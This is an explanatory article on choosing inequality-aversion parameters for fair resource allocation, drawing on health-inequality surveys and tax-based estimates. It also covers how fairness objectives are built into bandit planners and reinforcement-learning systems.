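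Risk raises the same issue for an allocator that works from predictions. In Berger and Emmerling's example, two countries each have an equal chance of getting 10 or 20 units of consumption, and when one gets 10, the other gets 20. They set aversion to inequality at 0.7 and aversion to risk at 2. Combining the countries first gives a score of 14.4, because total consumption is certain and only inequality matters. Combining the possible outcomes first gives 13.3, because the countries have identical prospects and only risk matters. A lottery for one flat between a member of group A and a member of group B is similar, because their chances are equal before the draw but only one has the flat afterwards. A designer who applies β and ω to predicted welfare judges the lottery by those chances, while one who applies them to each possible outcome and then averages judges it by the results of the draw.

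## How are the aversion parameters chosen?

One way to judge a value of ε is by how much waste it allows in a transfer. In 1975 the American economist Arthur Okun compared redistribution to carrying water in a leaky bucket. Suppose the allocator takes a small amount from the person at 16 to give to the person at 4, and some of it leaks away. The transfer raises the score if the share that arrives is more than (4/16)^ε, which is 1/2 at ε = 0.5, 1/4 at ε = 1 and 1/16 at ε = 2. Someone who would stop the transfer once more than half leaked away therefore has an ε of 0.5. If the allocator takes a whole unit, the required share is slightly higher (0.27 instead of 0.25 at ε = 1), because the gap between the two people narrows as the unit moves.

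The same question works for β, the aversion to gaps between groups. If ω is 0, so that only group means count, a transfer from anyone in group A to anyone in group B is worth making when at least (5/10)^β of it arrives. This threshold is 71% at β = 0.5, 50% at β = 1 and 25% at β = 2. When ω is above 0, the designer has to ask about particular people. With ω = 1 and β = 2, taking from the person at 4 in group A to help the person at 9 in group B counts as an improvement even if 15% is lost. A designer who finds that unacceptable should lower β.

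### Surveys about health

Health economists have asked the public questions like these. *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England* (Robson, Asaria and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey in which respondents learned that the poorest fifth of people in England can expect 62 years in full health and the richest fifth 74. They then chose between two programmes seven times. Programme A always gave the richest fifth seven more years and the poorest fifth three. Programme B always gave the richest three more years, but gave the poorest eight in the first choice and fewer in each later one. The median respondent switched to A when B gave the poorest only about half a year more than A did, and the richest four years less. At that point, the two programmes score equally if ε is 10.95.

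Of the 244 people with usable answers, 82% would give up some total health to narrow the gap, and only 3% maximised the total. The 82% include a group (27% of all respondents) who preferred B even when it left the poorest fifth no better off than A did, or worse off. No value of ε can represent this preference, which is known as levelling down.

An ε of 10.95 makes a year for the poorest fifth count about seven times as much as a year for the richest. The ratio is no larger because 74 is only 19% more than 62. In *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*, Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026) repeated the exercise with Dutch adults and collected median values from other countries. The last column below shows the weight each median implies for a small gain to someone at 62, relative to the same gain to someone at 74.

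| Country | Groups in the question | Median ε | Weight at 62 relative to 74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Unlabelled | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Netherlands | Unlabelled | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| Netherlands | Richest and poorest fifths | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| England | Richest and poorest fifths | 10.95 | 7 |
| United States | Richest and poorest fifths | 12.1 | 9 |
| Japan | Richest and poorest fifths | 13.9 | 12 |
| Australia | Richest and poorest fifths | 27.2 | 122 |

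The Australian and Dutch studies screened respondents differently, which can strongly affect the results, so they don't show that Australians care far more about inequality than the Dutch. The Dutch researchers kept 472 of the 1,101 people who finished, after checking whether they could read a graph, understood the task and answered consistently. Among the least careful respondents whose answers fitted any category, 20% chose the more equal programme every time, compared with 5% among the most careful. Some of the extreme egalitarianism in such surveys probably comes from people clicking the same button each time.

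### Does it matter who the groups are?

To set β and ω separately, a designer needs to know whether people care more about a gap when it is between social groups. The surveys can help because they describe everyone in a group as having the same life expectancy. A group's score then equals each member's welfare level, x, and the two-parameter function gives each member a weight of x^(−β), whatever the value of ω. Answers about rich and poor groups therefore measure β, while answers about people with no social label come closest to measuring ω.

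The largest difference comes from a small study of 80 people in Sheffield and Hull, *Does the UK-public's aversion to inequalities in health differ by group-labelling* (McNamara, Tsuchiya and Holmes, 2021). Half of them compared the poorest and richest fifths of society, with life expectancies of 77 and 84. The other half saw the same numbers for people with "Disease A" and "Disease B". For a treatment that adds three years of life, the median respondent in the first group gave the poorest fifth 3 times the weight of the richest, while the median respondent in the second gave Disease A only 1.75 times the weight of Disease B. These weights correspond to ε values of roughly 13 and 6.5.

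Some of that extra priority rested on a misunderstanding. Nearly half of those who saw the rich and poor labels explained their choice by saying that richer people could go private, although the survey had told them that nobody could get the benefit any other way. Others gave reasons that didn't depend on this mistake, such as poorer people's disadvantages elsewhere in life.

Two larger studies found much less group priority. In the Dutch survey, the median was 5.36 with and without income labels. Robson and colleagues compared each person's two sets of answers and found that 52% gave income no weight of its own, 31% favoured the poor and 18% favoured the rich. However, everyone answered the unlabelled questions first and may have repeated those answers for the labelled ones. This could not happen in Sheffield and Hull, where each person saw only one kind of label.

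In most surveys the poor group is also the less healthy one, so a respondent who helps it may be thinking only of health. *Aversion to Health Inequality* (Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti, 2023) separated poverty from poor health by assigning incomes at random. In the experiment, 337 people in the UK divided a budget among three hypothetical individuals, who had incomes only in later rounds. A unit of the budget bought more health for some individuals than for others, so equal health usually meant less health in total. The median ε was 3.2 without incomes and 3.5 with them. In a model fitted to everyone's choices together, the poorest individual's weight was only about 22% larger than the richest's, beyond any priority for poor health.

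Equality of opportunity suggests that this priority for poorer groups should grow when people learn that low income causes the ill health, but on average it did not. So there is evidence that the public gives some priority to poorer groups as such, but no evidence that this priority is strong. Hurley, Mentzakis and Walli-Attaei (2020) also found that people in Canada were more averse to health gaps related to income than to health gaps alone.

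Nearly all of this concerns income. A value of β for racial or ethnic groups would need its own survey. *Aversion to income, ethnic, and geographic related health inequality* (Boujaoude, Dalziel and Cookson, 2025) reports one such survey, which asked Australians about Indigenous and non-Indigenous people as well as rich and poor.

### Values from taxes and official guidance

For income, economists often infer ε from how governments tax. The usual method assumes that everyone should give up the same amount of welfare in tax, and that welfare depends on income through the power function. If income y rises by a pound, the welfare it would bring before tax and the welfare it brings after tax T must then rise equally, so y^(−ε) = (1 − m)(y − T)^(−ε), where m is the marginal tax rate. Taking logarithms gives

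$$\varepsilon = \frac{\log(1-\text{marginal rate})}{\log(1-\text{average rate})}$$

A tax schedule that takes 20% of someone's income, and 30% of the last pound, implies an ε of 1.6, while a flat tax implies 1. The weak point is the assumption that governments set taxes so that everyone makes an equal sacrifice. They also set taxes to win elections and to avoid discouraging work, and the formula counts the effects of those aims as part of a view about fairness.

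Official guidance uses values in the same range. The Green Book is the UK Treasury's guide for departments on appraising spending. *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes a value of 1.0 when comparing benefits now with benefits to a richer future population, and cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. The 2022 Green Book suggested 1.3 for weighting benefits by the recipients' income. At 1.3, a pound for someone on half the median income counts about two and a half times as much as one for someone on the median.

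Both British figures need checking before anyone uses them. Webster (2026) explains in *The Green Book 2026* that the Treasury updated the Green Book after a 2025 review. According to Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*, the new version encourages departments more strongly to use distributional weights where relevant. The value of 1.0 for discounting also came under review in HM Treasury's *Green Book discount rate review 2026* (2026). In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget recommended 1.4 in 2023, but a January 2025 executive order directed it to revoke that guidance and restore the 2003 version, which contains no such value.

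These official numbers mostly describe how quickly an extra pound becomes less useful as people get richer. A prioritarian would also give priority to people with low well-being, and so would want a higher ε for income than the Treasury's.

### Why a value does not carry over

Swapping the parameters between income and health produces weights that people did not mean by their answers. Using the Treasury's 1.3 for health would make a year for the poorest fifth count only 1.26 times as much as a year for the richest. If the English 10.95 were used for income, a pound for someone on a quarter of another person's income would count almost four million times as much.

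This happens because ε works on ratios. Incomes differ by large ratios and life expectancies by small ones, and the ratio also depends on where the scale starts. If a designer measures health as years lived beyond 50, the two fifths are at 12 and 24 years, and an ε of 2.8 gives the same weight of seven. The slider experiment may have produced lower values of ε partly because its participants built up each person's health from zero.

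Applying an aversion parameter for levels of welfare to gains is worse. Programme B first gave the poorest fifth eight years and the richest fifth three. An allocator that counted only those gains as welfare and used ε = 10.95 would give the next year to the richest fifth because they had gained less. It would weight a year for them about 46,000 times as heavily as a year for the poorest fifth. Many allocators count only what people get from the allocation, so using a value from a survey about how well off people are can reverse the priority that respondents meant to express.

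The weight also depends on the kind of benefit. In Sheffield and Hull, the median weight for the poorest fifth was 3 for extra years of life, 2 for pain relief and 1.5 for help with walking, although the gap in life expectancy was the same.

Carrying over the weight and recalculating the parameter is safer. The designer picks two people at levels typical of the allocator's data and decides how many times more a small gain should count for the worse-off one. The parameter is the logarithm of that number divided by the logarithm of the ratio between the two people's levels.

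### Relative, absolute and rank-based aversion

The dependence on ratios is itself a choice. The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm questioned it with a story from May 1968, when a general strike ended in a 13% rise for everyone. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, retell it: labourers on £80 a month got £10 more, executives on £800 got £100 more, and the radicals felt cheated. The rise would have left the Atkinson index unchanged. Kolm's alternative responds to absolute differences:

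$$W_\kappa = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\kappa u_i}\right)$$

A small gain for a person with welfare u now has a weight proportional to e^(−κu), so the relative weight of two people depends only on the difference between their welfare levels. With κ = 0.116, the person at 4 has four times the weight of the person at 16, the same ratio as at ε = 1. Unlike ε, κ depends on the units. The English survey gave a median κ of 0.15 with health measured in years, which would be 0.0125 with health measured in months. The function also stays finite when someone has zero welfare.

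Rank-based functions use the order of welfare levels, not their ratios or distances. Pardeshi and colleagues, whose allocator can learn with any of the three types of function, define the generalised Gini function as a weighted sum of the ranked welfare levels, with the largest weight on the lowest. For four people, the weights that match the ordinary Gini coefficient are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16. They give the running example a score of 4.375, which is the mean (7.5) multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient (0.417).

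The table shows the weight of the person at 4 relative to the person at 16 under each approach:

| | Now | Everyone's welfare doubles | Everyone gains 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative (ε = 1) | 4 | 4 | 1.9 |
| Absolute (κ = 0.116) | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Rank-based (Gini) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Rank weights have the odd effect that a third person's welfare can determine how much an optimiser transfers between two others. Suppose it can move welfare from the person at 16 to the person at 4, but half is lost in the transfer. At ε = 1, it stops when they have 12 and 6. With the Gini weights, it stops at 9 and 7.5, because the giver has then fallen to the level of the person at 9 in group B. The ratio between the top and bottom weights also grows with the population. With 1,000 people, the worst-off person counts 1,999 times as much as the best-off person, even if their welfare levels are almost identical.

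The kind of quantity used to measure welfare is a better guide to the right type of aversion than survey data. Relative aversion suits a quantity with a real zero and arbitrary units, such as income, while absolute aversion suits a score with an arbitrary zero, like many scales of need. Rank weights make sense only if the size of a gap is uninformative. Survey data don't settle which type is right. In the slider experiment by Robson and colleagues, relative aversion fitted people's choices slightly better than absolute aversion.

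### Aversion that changes with overall welfare

Hospitals normally treat the sickest patients first, but in a disaster they switch to those most likely to survive. Echenique and colleagues model this with an aversion that depends on how well the whole population is doing.

A rule that switches between two objectives can contradict itself. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator for two patients, and it would double either patient's chance of survival, from 10% to 20% for the frail patient or from 50% to 100% for the strong one. The hospital maximises the average chance of survival in a crisis and the lowest chance otherwise. It defines a crisis as welfare below 40%, where welfare is whichever of the two it is maximising. If it assumes a crisis, it treats the strong patient, and the average of 55% means there is no crisis. If it assumes normal times, it treats the frail patient, and the lowest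 chance of 20% means there is a crisis.

Their solution is to make the score v determine its own aversion. In the simplest version, v is a weighted average of mean survival and the lowest chance of survival, and the weight on the lowest chance is v itself:

$$v = (1-v)\cdot\text{mean} + v\cdot\text{lowest}, \quad\text{so}\quad v = \frac{\text{mean}}{1+\text{mean}-\text{lowest}}$$

With 100 such patients and 50 ventilators, the best policy depends on how many patients are frail:

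| Frail patients | Who gets ventilators first | Expected survivors | Lowest chance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Frail | 67 | 20% | 0.456 |
| 10 | Strong | 71 | 10% | 0.441 |
| 30 | Frail | 51 | 20% | 0.389 |
| 30 | Strong | 63 | 10% | 0.412 |

The policy switches at about 19 frail patients. With fewer ventilators it switches sooner.

The example does not show that variable aversion is needed. Putting frail patients first saves 4 fewer lives when there are 10 of them and 12 fewer when there are 30. Because of this larger loss, a hospital that always gave the lowest chance a weight of 0.45 would make the same two choices. Variable aversion is needed only if someone's judgement changes when everything is scaled up or down together.

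The paper's income example does have that form, but in the opposite direction. Someone may prefer two people on $50,000 each to one on $95,000 and one on $25,000, yet prefer incomes of $190,000 and $50,000 to $100,000 each. Every function in the ε family treats these two choices alike. Echenique and colleagues show that the same approach can make aversion rise as welfare falls, and cite Indonesia, which directed scholarships to its poorest students during the 1997 financial crisis.

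Evidence about people's attitudes is also mixed. The paper cites a 2025 study by Costa-Font and Cowell in which aversion to inequality falls as income rises. But *How does exposure to COVID-19 influence health and income inequality aversion?* (2021) found less aversion among people in Britain, Italy and Germany whose health or finances the pandemic had harmed. A designer should therefore use variable aversion only when there is a specific reason for the direction in which it varies, such as an existing triage policy.

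### Avoiding a single value

Decision-makers often don't need to settle on an exact value of ε. Robson and colleagues describe two ways of spending a fixed budget on bowel cancer screening in England. Reminders for everyone would add 4,000 years of healthy life per 100,000 people, while reminders aimed at poorer areas would add 3,850 but narrow the health gap. The targeted programme scores higher once ε exceeds 8, so decision-makers only have to judge whether their ε is above or below 8. The targeted programme scores higher with the English median of 10.95, but the universal one scores higher with the Dutch 5.4 or the slider experiment's 3.2, so the policy here would depend on which survey was used.

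Fleurbaey and colleagues offer a test that covers every β at once. The designer fixes ω and calculates each group's score under two allocations. The designer then compares the allocations by their lowest score, by the sum of their two lowest scores, and so on up to the sum of all their scores. If the first allocation is higher in every comparison, it is at least as good for every β above ω.

They present the test as exact, but an allocation can fail it and still be better at every such β. With ω = 1, group scores of 5 and 9 are better than scores of 3 and 14 for every β of 1 or more, even though their sum is lower. At ω = 1 the designer can use a sharper test that compares products instead of sums. The first allocation passes this test because its lowest score is higher (5 against 3) and so is the product of its scores (45 against 42).

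When no allocation is best across the whole range of ε, the designer can show decision-makers a few policies and describe what each would do, as researchers did with the 13 policymakers in Los Angeles. There may be very few to compare. In the example of refugees and two towns, every ε from zero to infinity leads to one of two placements, except at the one value where they tie. On average, one placement has five fewer people in work overall than the other, but five more from the group with poor prospects. A city council can debate those two outcomes without discussing ε.

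### Who should set the values?

McNamara and colleagues cite an argument that in democracies the public's views should determine the parameter when the resources are public. This has obvious appeal for a national health service, but members of the public differ widely. In the slider experiment, the middle 80% of participants had values of ε from 0.7 to 104. Somebody has to decide how to combine the answers, and that decision can change which policy is chosen. Robson and colleagues simulated a choice between a policy with more total health and one with less inequality. The first policy came out better under a single ε fitted to everyone's answers together, but the second came out better for 51% of participants when judged by their own values.

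Someone also has to decide whose answers count. The Dutch quality checks removed older, poorer and less educated people more often than others. The researchers reweighted the sample by age, sex and education, which cannot correct for differences they did not observe. They also found that feeling closer to the poorer group went with greater aversion to inequality, but only among respondents whom a separate question classed as selfish. One remedy is to ask people to choose without knowing which position they will occupy. Health surveys generally don't do this, according to *Incorporating inequality aversion in health-care priority setting*, which also calls the existing estimates unclear.

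A majority's preferences are an even weaker basis for choosing β when the groups are racial or religious, because the majority may be the better-off group. Between 5% and 24% of the British participants favoured richer people's health, depending on the method of analysis. A survey about ethnicity could similarly record prejudice.

The best candidate to choose the values is therefore the body already accountable for the allocation, such as a health ministry or a housing authority with elected oversight. It can use surveys as evidence, hear from the people waiting for the good, and stay within the law on group preferences. It should publish the values, the loss each one tolerates in a transfer from a better-off group to a worse-off one, and the decisions they change, so that others can object. The engineers who build the allocator can calculate these effects, but they have no mandate to choose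 ε, and accepting the software's default of zero counts as choosing it.

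## How is the objective built into systems that plan and learn?

Once a designer has chosen the aversion parameters, an optimiser has to find the allocation with the highest score. This is fairly easy when the score is a plain sum. SAHELI can calculate the value of each call separately, and only has to consider mothers together to stay within the number of calls available. An objective that favours the worse off often makes it impossible to value each call separately.

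### Why a sum is easier to optimise

Suppose the objective is the sum of the logarithms of each group's total welfare, and group B has two members, with welfare 9 and 1. Giving one more unit to the member at 9 raises the group's total from 10 to 11 and adds log(11/10) = 0.095 to the score. If the other member had 11 instead of 1, the same unit would raise the total from 20 to 21 and add only 0.049. The value of helping one person depends on the welfare of the rest of the group, so the allocator can't score people separately.

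Functions that add up one term per person, like those in the ε family, avoid this problem in a single decision. But they are harder to use when benefits accumulate over time, because the value of another benefit depends on what the person has already had. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using the generalised Gini function, which puts more weight on lower welfare levels. An allocator has one last unit to give to one of two people. If their totals so far are 10 and 2, it should go to the second person, and if the totals are 2 and 10, to the first. The two people's current condition may be the same in both cases, so a rule that looks only at the present must get one case wrong. An allocator that maximises the plain sum of benefits can ignore past benefits, since they add the same amount to the score of every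 option.

The usual solution is to store the running totals and reward the allocator at each step for the change in welfare. If R_t is the list of everyone's totals at step t, the rewards over T steps add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[W(R_{t+1}) - W(R_t)\big] = W(R_T) - W(R_0)$$

because all the terms in between cancel. An ordinary learning algorithm, which maximises a sum of rewards, will then maximise final welfare. Kumar and Yeoh (2026) use rewards of this kind in *Learning Fairness in Multi-agent Systems with Distributed-Evaluation, Centralized-Allocation*.

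The disadvantage is that the problem the system must solve becomes much larger. A mother who is either listening or not has two possible states, but she has 42 if the allocator must also track how many of the past 20 weeks she listened. Some fairness measures need less memory. For example, when Kumar and Yeoh use the variance, each person's reward depends only on that person's total and the average total.

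Blandin and Kash (2024) apply the idea to groups in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards*. Their allocator is a lender whose decisions affect the future credit scores of two groups. Its reward is a weighted sum of three parts: the lender's profit, the two groups' average scores, and the reduction in the gap between those averages, where the gap is a running total over time. If one group has been 50 points behind for a year, the total returns to zero only after that group has been 50 points ahead for a year. A designer who only wants the groups to be equal from now on should use the current gap instead.

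### Expected welfare or the welfare of expectations?

As the lottery for a flat showed, a designer has to decide whether to average over the possible outcomes before or after applying the welfare function. Suppose two people each have 4, and the allocator has three options. It can give the first person 12 more units, toss a coin to decide who gets the 12, or choose a less productive option that gives each person 5. The table shows the equally distributed equivalent at ε = 1:

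| Option | Possible results | Welfare of expected levels | Expected welfare of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give 12 to the first person | 16 and 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Toss a coin for the 12 | 16 and 4, or 4 and 16 | 10 | 8 |
| Give 5 to each | 9 and 9 | 9 | 9 |

If the designer averages each person's results before applying the welfare function, each person expects 10 from the coin toss, and the coin toss is the best option. If the designer applies the welfare function to each result and then averages, the coin toss is no better than simply favouring the first person, and both are worse than the safe option.

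Pardeshi and colleagues average first, partly to avoid the zeros that result when most people get nothing, and partly because each person's average benefit approaches the expected one when the allocator repeats the same lottery many times. In the example, if the allocator tosses a coin twelve times for one unit each, instead of once for all 12, the score based on results rises from 8 to about 9.8, close to the 10 based on expectations. This is a good argument for averaging first when allocating weekly phone calls, but a weak one when allocating flats, because most applicants will get a flat once or never.

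*Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* by Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues (2024) proves that when everyone is identical at the outset and the allocator's rule treats people symmetrically, the allocator can maximise the generalised Gini function of expected benefits by maximising their sum. The same holds for alpha-fairness. This makes the problem far easier to solve, but only because the objective is satisfied by equal expected benefits, even if the benefits people actually receive are unequal.

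For example, suppose an allocator gives one treatment per round to one of two identical people, for ten rounds. A treatment is worth 2 to someone who also had the previous one, and 1 otherwise. If the allocator tosses a coin in the first round and then treats the same person every time, one person ends up with 19 and the other with 0, but each had an expected benefit of 9.5 before the toss. If it alternates, each gets 5. A function of expected benefits ranks the coin toss higher however large ε is, while maximin applied to the results ranks alternating higher.

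Siddique and colleagues also argue for the welfare of expected benefits, and say that expected welfare cannot guarantee fairness. But the running totals in their method record what people actually received, so the sum of its rewards is the expected welfare of the results. The two measures are equal only when outcomes are certain or the welfare function is linear. Their method still has some justification, because for a concave function expected welfare is never higher than the welfare of expected benefits, so raising expected welfare raises the guaranteed minimum for their stated objective. In the coin example, however, their method would choose the safe option, while the toss scores higher on their stated objective.

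*α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) takes an intermediate approach, applying the welfare function to each participant's expected total from a given starting point and then averaging over starting points. The score is therefore lowered by inequality due to where people start, but not by inequality due to later luck.

The right approach depends on the good being allocated. We need the welfare of expectations to explain why a coin toss for a single flat is fairer than giving it to a friend, and the expected welfare of results to justify avoiding very unequal outcomes. The choice makes little difference for small, frequent benefits. For large, rare ones, a designer who scores expectations should also check how unequal the results are.

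### Splitting a budget between groups

*Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes the clearest group-level system. In a *bandit* problem, named after the slot machine, a planner repeatedly chooses which of several "arms" to pull. In a *restless* bandit, the arms change even when nobody pulls them. Each arm can stand for a patient who moves between states, such as engaged and disengaged, with probabilities that depend on whether the patient gets help. The planner can help only a fixed number of patients each round.

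Solving this exactly is infeasible for large populations, since 100 patients with two states each have 2¹⁰⁰ joint states. The standard shortcut is the *Whittle index*, the penalty per intervention at which helping and not helping a patient would be equally good. The planner computes this index for each patient and helps those with the highest values. Replacing the budget with a penalty on each intervention turns each patient into a separate small problem, but this works only because the objective is a sum over patients.

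Killian and colleagues began with a programme that lends glucose monitors to people with diabetes. One group responds quickly, a second needs the monitors for about twice as long, and a third improves without them. A planner that maximises the total benefit sends the monitors to the first group. Giving every group equal access is also a poor solution because it wastes monitors on the third.

The solution has two levels. At the upper level, the planner divides the budget between groups by maximin or Nash welfare. At the lower level, it maximises the plain sum within each group using the usual Whittle ranking. In the two-parameter function, ω is 0, and β is 1 for Nash welfare or infinite for maximin. The system therefore gives priority to worse-off groups but not to worse-off people within each group.

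For maximin, the planner uses an algorithm called *water filling*, named for how water fills the lowest parts of an uneven basin first. It starts with no budget for anyone and estimates each group's value per member. It gives one unit to the group with the lowest value, recalculates that group's value, and repeats until the budget runs out. Because a larger budget never lowers a group's value, always giving the next unit to the group with the lowest value produces the highest possible minimum.

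To maximize Nash welfare, the planner gives each unit to the group whose value would rise by the largest proportion, which also gives the largest rise in the logarithm of that value. Each further unit raises a group's logarithm by less, so choosing the best group for each unit also produces the best final split.

Killian and colleagues illustrate the difference with two groups whose values are V₁ = 2b + 1 and V₂ = 4(b + 1), where b is the group's budget, and two units to share:

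| Units to groups 1 and 2 | V₁ | V₂ | Sum | Product | Best for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 12 | 13 | 12 | Total |
| 1 and 1 | 3 | 8 | 11 | 24 | Nash welfare |
| 2 and 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 20 | Maximin |

Group 1 starts with a value of 1 and group 2 with a value of 4. Water filling gives the first unit to group 1, raising its value to 3. That is still the lowest value, so group 1 gets the second unit too. The Nash algorithm also gives the first unit to group 1, because the unit would triple that group's value but only double group 2's. A second unit would raise group 1's value by only two-thirds, so the algorithm gives that unit to group 2. For other values of β, the best split changes at about 0.4 and again at about 1.8.

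Maximin can be very wasteful when one group's value hardly responds to resources. Suppose there are two units to allocate, and a group that receives b units has a value of 100(b + 1) if it is the first group and 0.01(b + 1) if it is the second. Maximin gives both units to the second group, which raises that group's value from 0.01 to 0.03 and leaves the first group at 100 instead of the 300 it would have with both units. Nash welfare gives each group one unit, because it depends only on proportional gains.

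### Why Nash welfare favours small groups

Suppose one group has 5 members and another has 20, everyone starts with a value of 1, and each intervention raises one person's value to 2. The first intervention would raise the small group's total by 20%, from 5 to 6, or the large group's by 5%, from 20 to 21. With ten interventions, the Nash algorithm helps all five members of the small group first, then five of the twenty in the large group.

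This bias arises when each group counts equally regardless of its size. Dividing each group's total by its number of members doesn't remove the bias, because it multiplies every product by the same factor.

Killian and colleagues correct the bias by copying randomly chosen members of the smaller groups until all groups are the same size. They run the Nash algorithm on these enlarged groups, then scale each group's budget back in proportion to its real size. In the example, the copying makes the two groups identical, so the small group receives 2 of the 10 interventions and the large group receives 8. Each person then has a 40% chance of help. The correction relies on a conjecture, supported by their experiments, that doubling a group's membership and budget roughly doubles its value.

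A simpler correction is to multiply each group's logarithm by its number of members, as the population-weighted version of the two-parameter function does when β is 1. In this example, that also gives 2 and 8.

The same bias can affect constraints. *Equity by Design in Task Allocation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an auction in which workers bid for tasks and the organiser limits the gap between groups' expected gains. Each group's gain is the total over its members, so if a group of 10 and a group of 100 must gain equally, members of the smaller group gain ten times as much on average.

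### What the simulations found

Killian and colleagues ran every experiment for 20 rounds and repeated it 25 times. They measured fairness by the Gini coefficient of the groups' average outcomes, which ignores inequality within each group.

The first experiment used 100 invented people in five groups. Three groups, one with only five members, responded to help, and the other two hardly responded. With 20 interventions a round, the Gini coefficient was about 20 times lower under maximin and 10 times lower under the corrected Nash policy than under the policy that maximised total reward. Total reward fell only slightly under both. With 33 interventions, maximin gave many of them to the two groups that hardly responded, and total reward fell further. The corrected Nash policy did not target those groups, and total reward stayed high. The uncorrected Nash policy gave far too many interventions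 to the group of five.

A second experiment simulated 200 mothers in a telephone health programme, grouped by how readily they responded to calls. The fair policies made outcomes two to four times more equal and reduced the total by at most 15%. The third simulated 300 people with diabetes in six groups defined by age and sex, using published data on how the disease progresses and how often people leave such programmes. Maximin made outcomes 1.5 times more equal when blood sugar was the only goal, and 2.5 times more equal when blood sugar and staying in the programme counted equally, with almost no reduction in the total.

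Achieving these gains reduced the total only a little, partly because the policy that maximised it had neglected a group that was only slightly harder to help. The case with 33 interventions shows that the total can fall further when the worst-off groups barely respond.

The proofs support the method less strongly than the simulations do. The planner approximates each group's value, and Killian and colleagues prove a limit on the approximation error for groups of identical people. For 100 people, 20 interventions a round and 20 rounds, that limit is 1,600, while the total reward can't exceed 2,000.

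### Learning who benefits while allocating

Killian and colleagues assume that the planner already knows how each person responds to help, but Pardeshi and colleagues do not. In their setting, k identical resources arrive each round for n people, and the allocator chooses each person's probability of getting one. It learns how much a person benefits only by giving that person the resource.

The algorithm first gives everyone the resource once. From then on, it estimates each person's benefit as their average so far plus a margin for uncertainty, which shrinks as that person gets the resource more often. It chooses the selection probabilities that would maximise welfare if these optimistic estimates were correct, draws exactly k people with those probabilities, and updates its estimates for the people it chose.

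The best probabilities depend strongly on ε. If μ_i is person i's average benefit and nobody's probability reaches 1, setting the derivatives of the welfare function equal gives

$$p_i \propto \mu_i^{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$$

Suppose one resource arrives each round, and it is worth 0.9 to one person and 0.3 to another:

| ε | Chance for the person who gains 0.9 | Chance for the person who gains 0.3 | Expected total benefit |
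|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 37% | 63% | 0.52 |
| ∞ | 25% | 75% | 0.45 |

Maximising Nash welfare gives everyone an equal chance of receiving the resource, so the allocator has nothing to learn. With ε above 1, the person who benefits less gets a higher chance, even if that person is already better off, because the objective counts only what people gain from the resource. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest extending the method to people who have some welfare without the resource, and most social programmes would need that extension.

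The algorithm's total shortfall, compared with an allocator that knew everyone's benefit from the start, grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Simulations with 50 people confirmed this for relative, absolute and rank-based aversion. But they measured this growth over 1,000 to 256,000 rounds, and an allocator that decides once a week would need 19 years to reach 1,000. Under relative and absolute aversion, the simulations also gave the first person about 175 times as much weight as the last, so they test how fast the algorithm learns but provide little evidence of how fair its allocations would be.

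### Training many agents with one fair objective

In the systems above, one planner allocates everything. Xu and colleagues study several learning programs, called agents, that act at the same time and affect each other's rewards. Such agents learn from the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better it turns out than the agent's usual behaviour. Xu and colleagues add up the advantages for all agents, after dividing each one by that agent's expected total reward raised to the power ε. (They also add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.)

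When learning, the agents weight each agent's gain or loss from an action by 1/u^ε, as in the welfare function, where u is the utility that agent expects. Suppose two agents expect utilities of 4 and 16, and an action would raise the first agent's utility by 1 and lower the second's by 3. At ε = 0, the weighted sum is 1 − 3 = −2, so the agents learn to avoid the action. At ε = 1, it is 1/4 − 3/16 = 1/16, so they learn to take it.

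The agents update one at a time, in random order, and each makes only a small change. Xu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this procedure never lowers the shared objective. That version ends at a point where no agent can improve the objective by changing its behaviour alone, although several agents might still improve it by changing together.

Practical versions of the method were tested in two computer games about shared resources. In Harvest, apples grow back only if the agents leave enough of them. In CleanUp, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, which earns the cleaner nothing directly. Stronger aversion to inequality generally led to a more equal distribution of apples. In Harvest, the fair agents also seemed to collect slightly more apples than agents trained to maximise the total. An older fair method without the mathematical guarantee did about as well as the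 better of the two new versions in Harvest and seemed to do better than both in CleanUp.

Training became unstable when ε was above 1. At ε = 1.5, an agent with an expected return of 100 has a thousandth of the weight of one with an expected return of 1, so learning depends almost entirely on the least successful agent. If that agent fails to explore, the others get little useful guidance. A designer may therefore be unable to train a system reliably with an ε of 2 or more, even with good moral reasons for choosing it.

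### Adjusting a system that is already trained

Retraining is expensive, and an agency may have bought a system that it can't retrain. Siddique and colleagues leave the original system unchanged and train a second, smaller network to estimate how each possible action would affect the generalised Gini function. This network takes the running totals and the current situation as input. At each decision, the method adds the network's estimate for each action, weighted by a single number, to the original system's score for that action.

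In a simulation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, this raised the population of the scarcer species and made the two populations more equal. The results were much worse in a game with four crops, where fairness meant harvesting all of them. The table shows average rewards for a system trained with PPO, a common learning algorithm:

| System | Total reward | Best crop | Worst crop |
|---|---|---|---|
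| Trained to maximise the total | 700 | 700 | 0.01 |
| Same system, adjusted afterwards | 804 | 724 | 0.03 |
| Trained from the start on the Gini objective | 483 | 203 | 52 |

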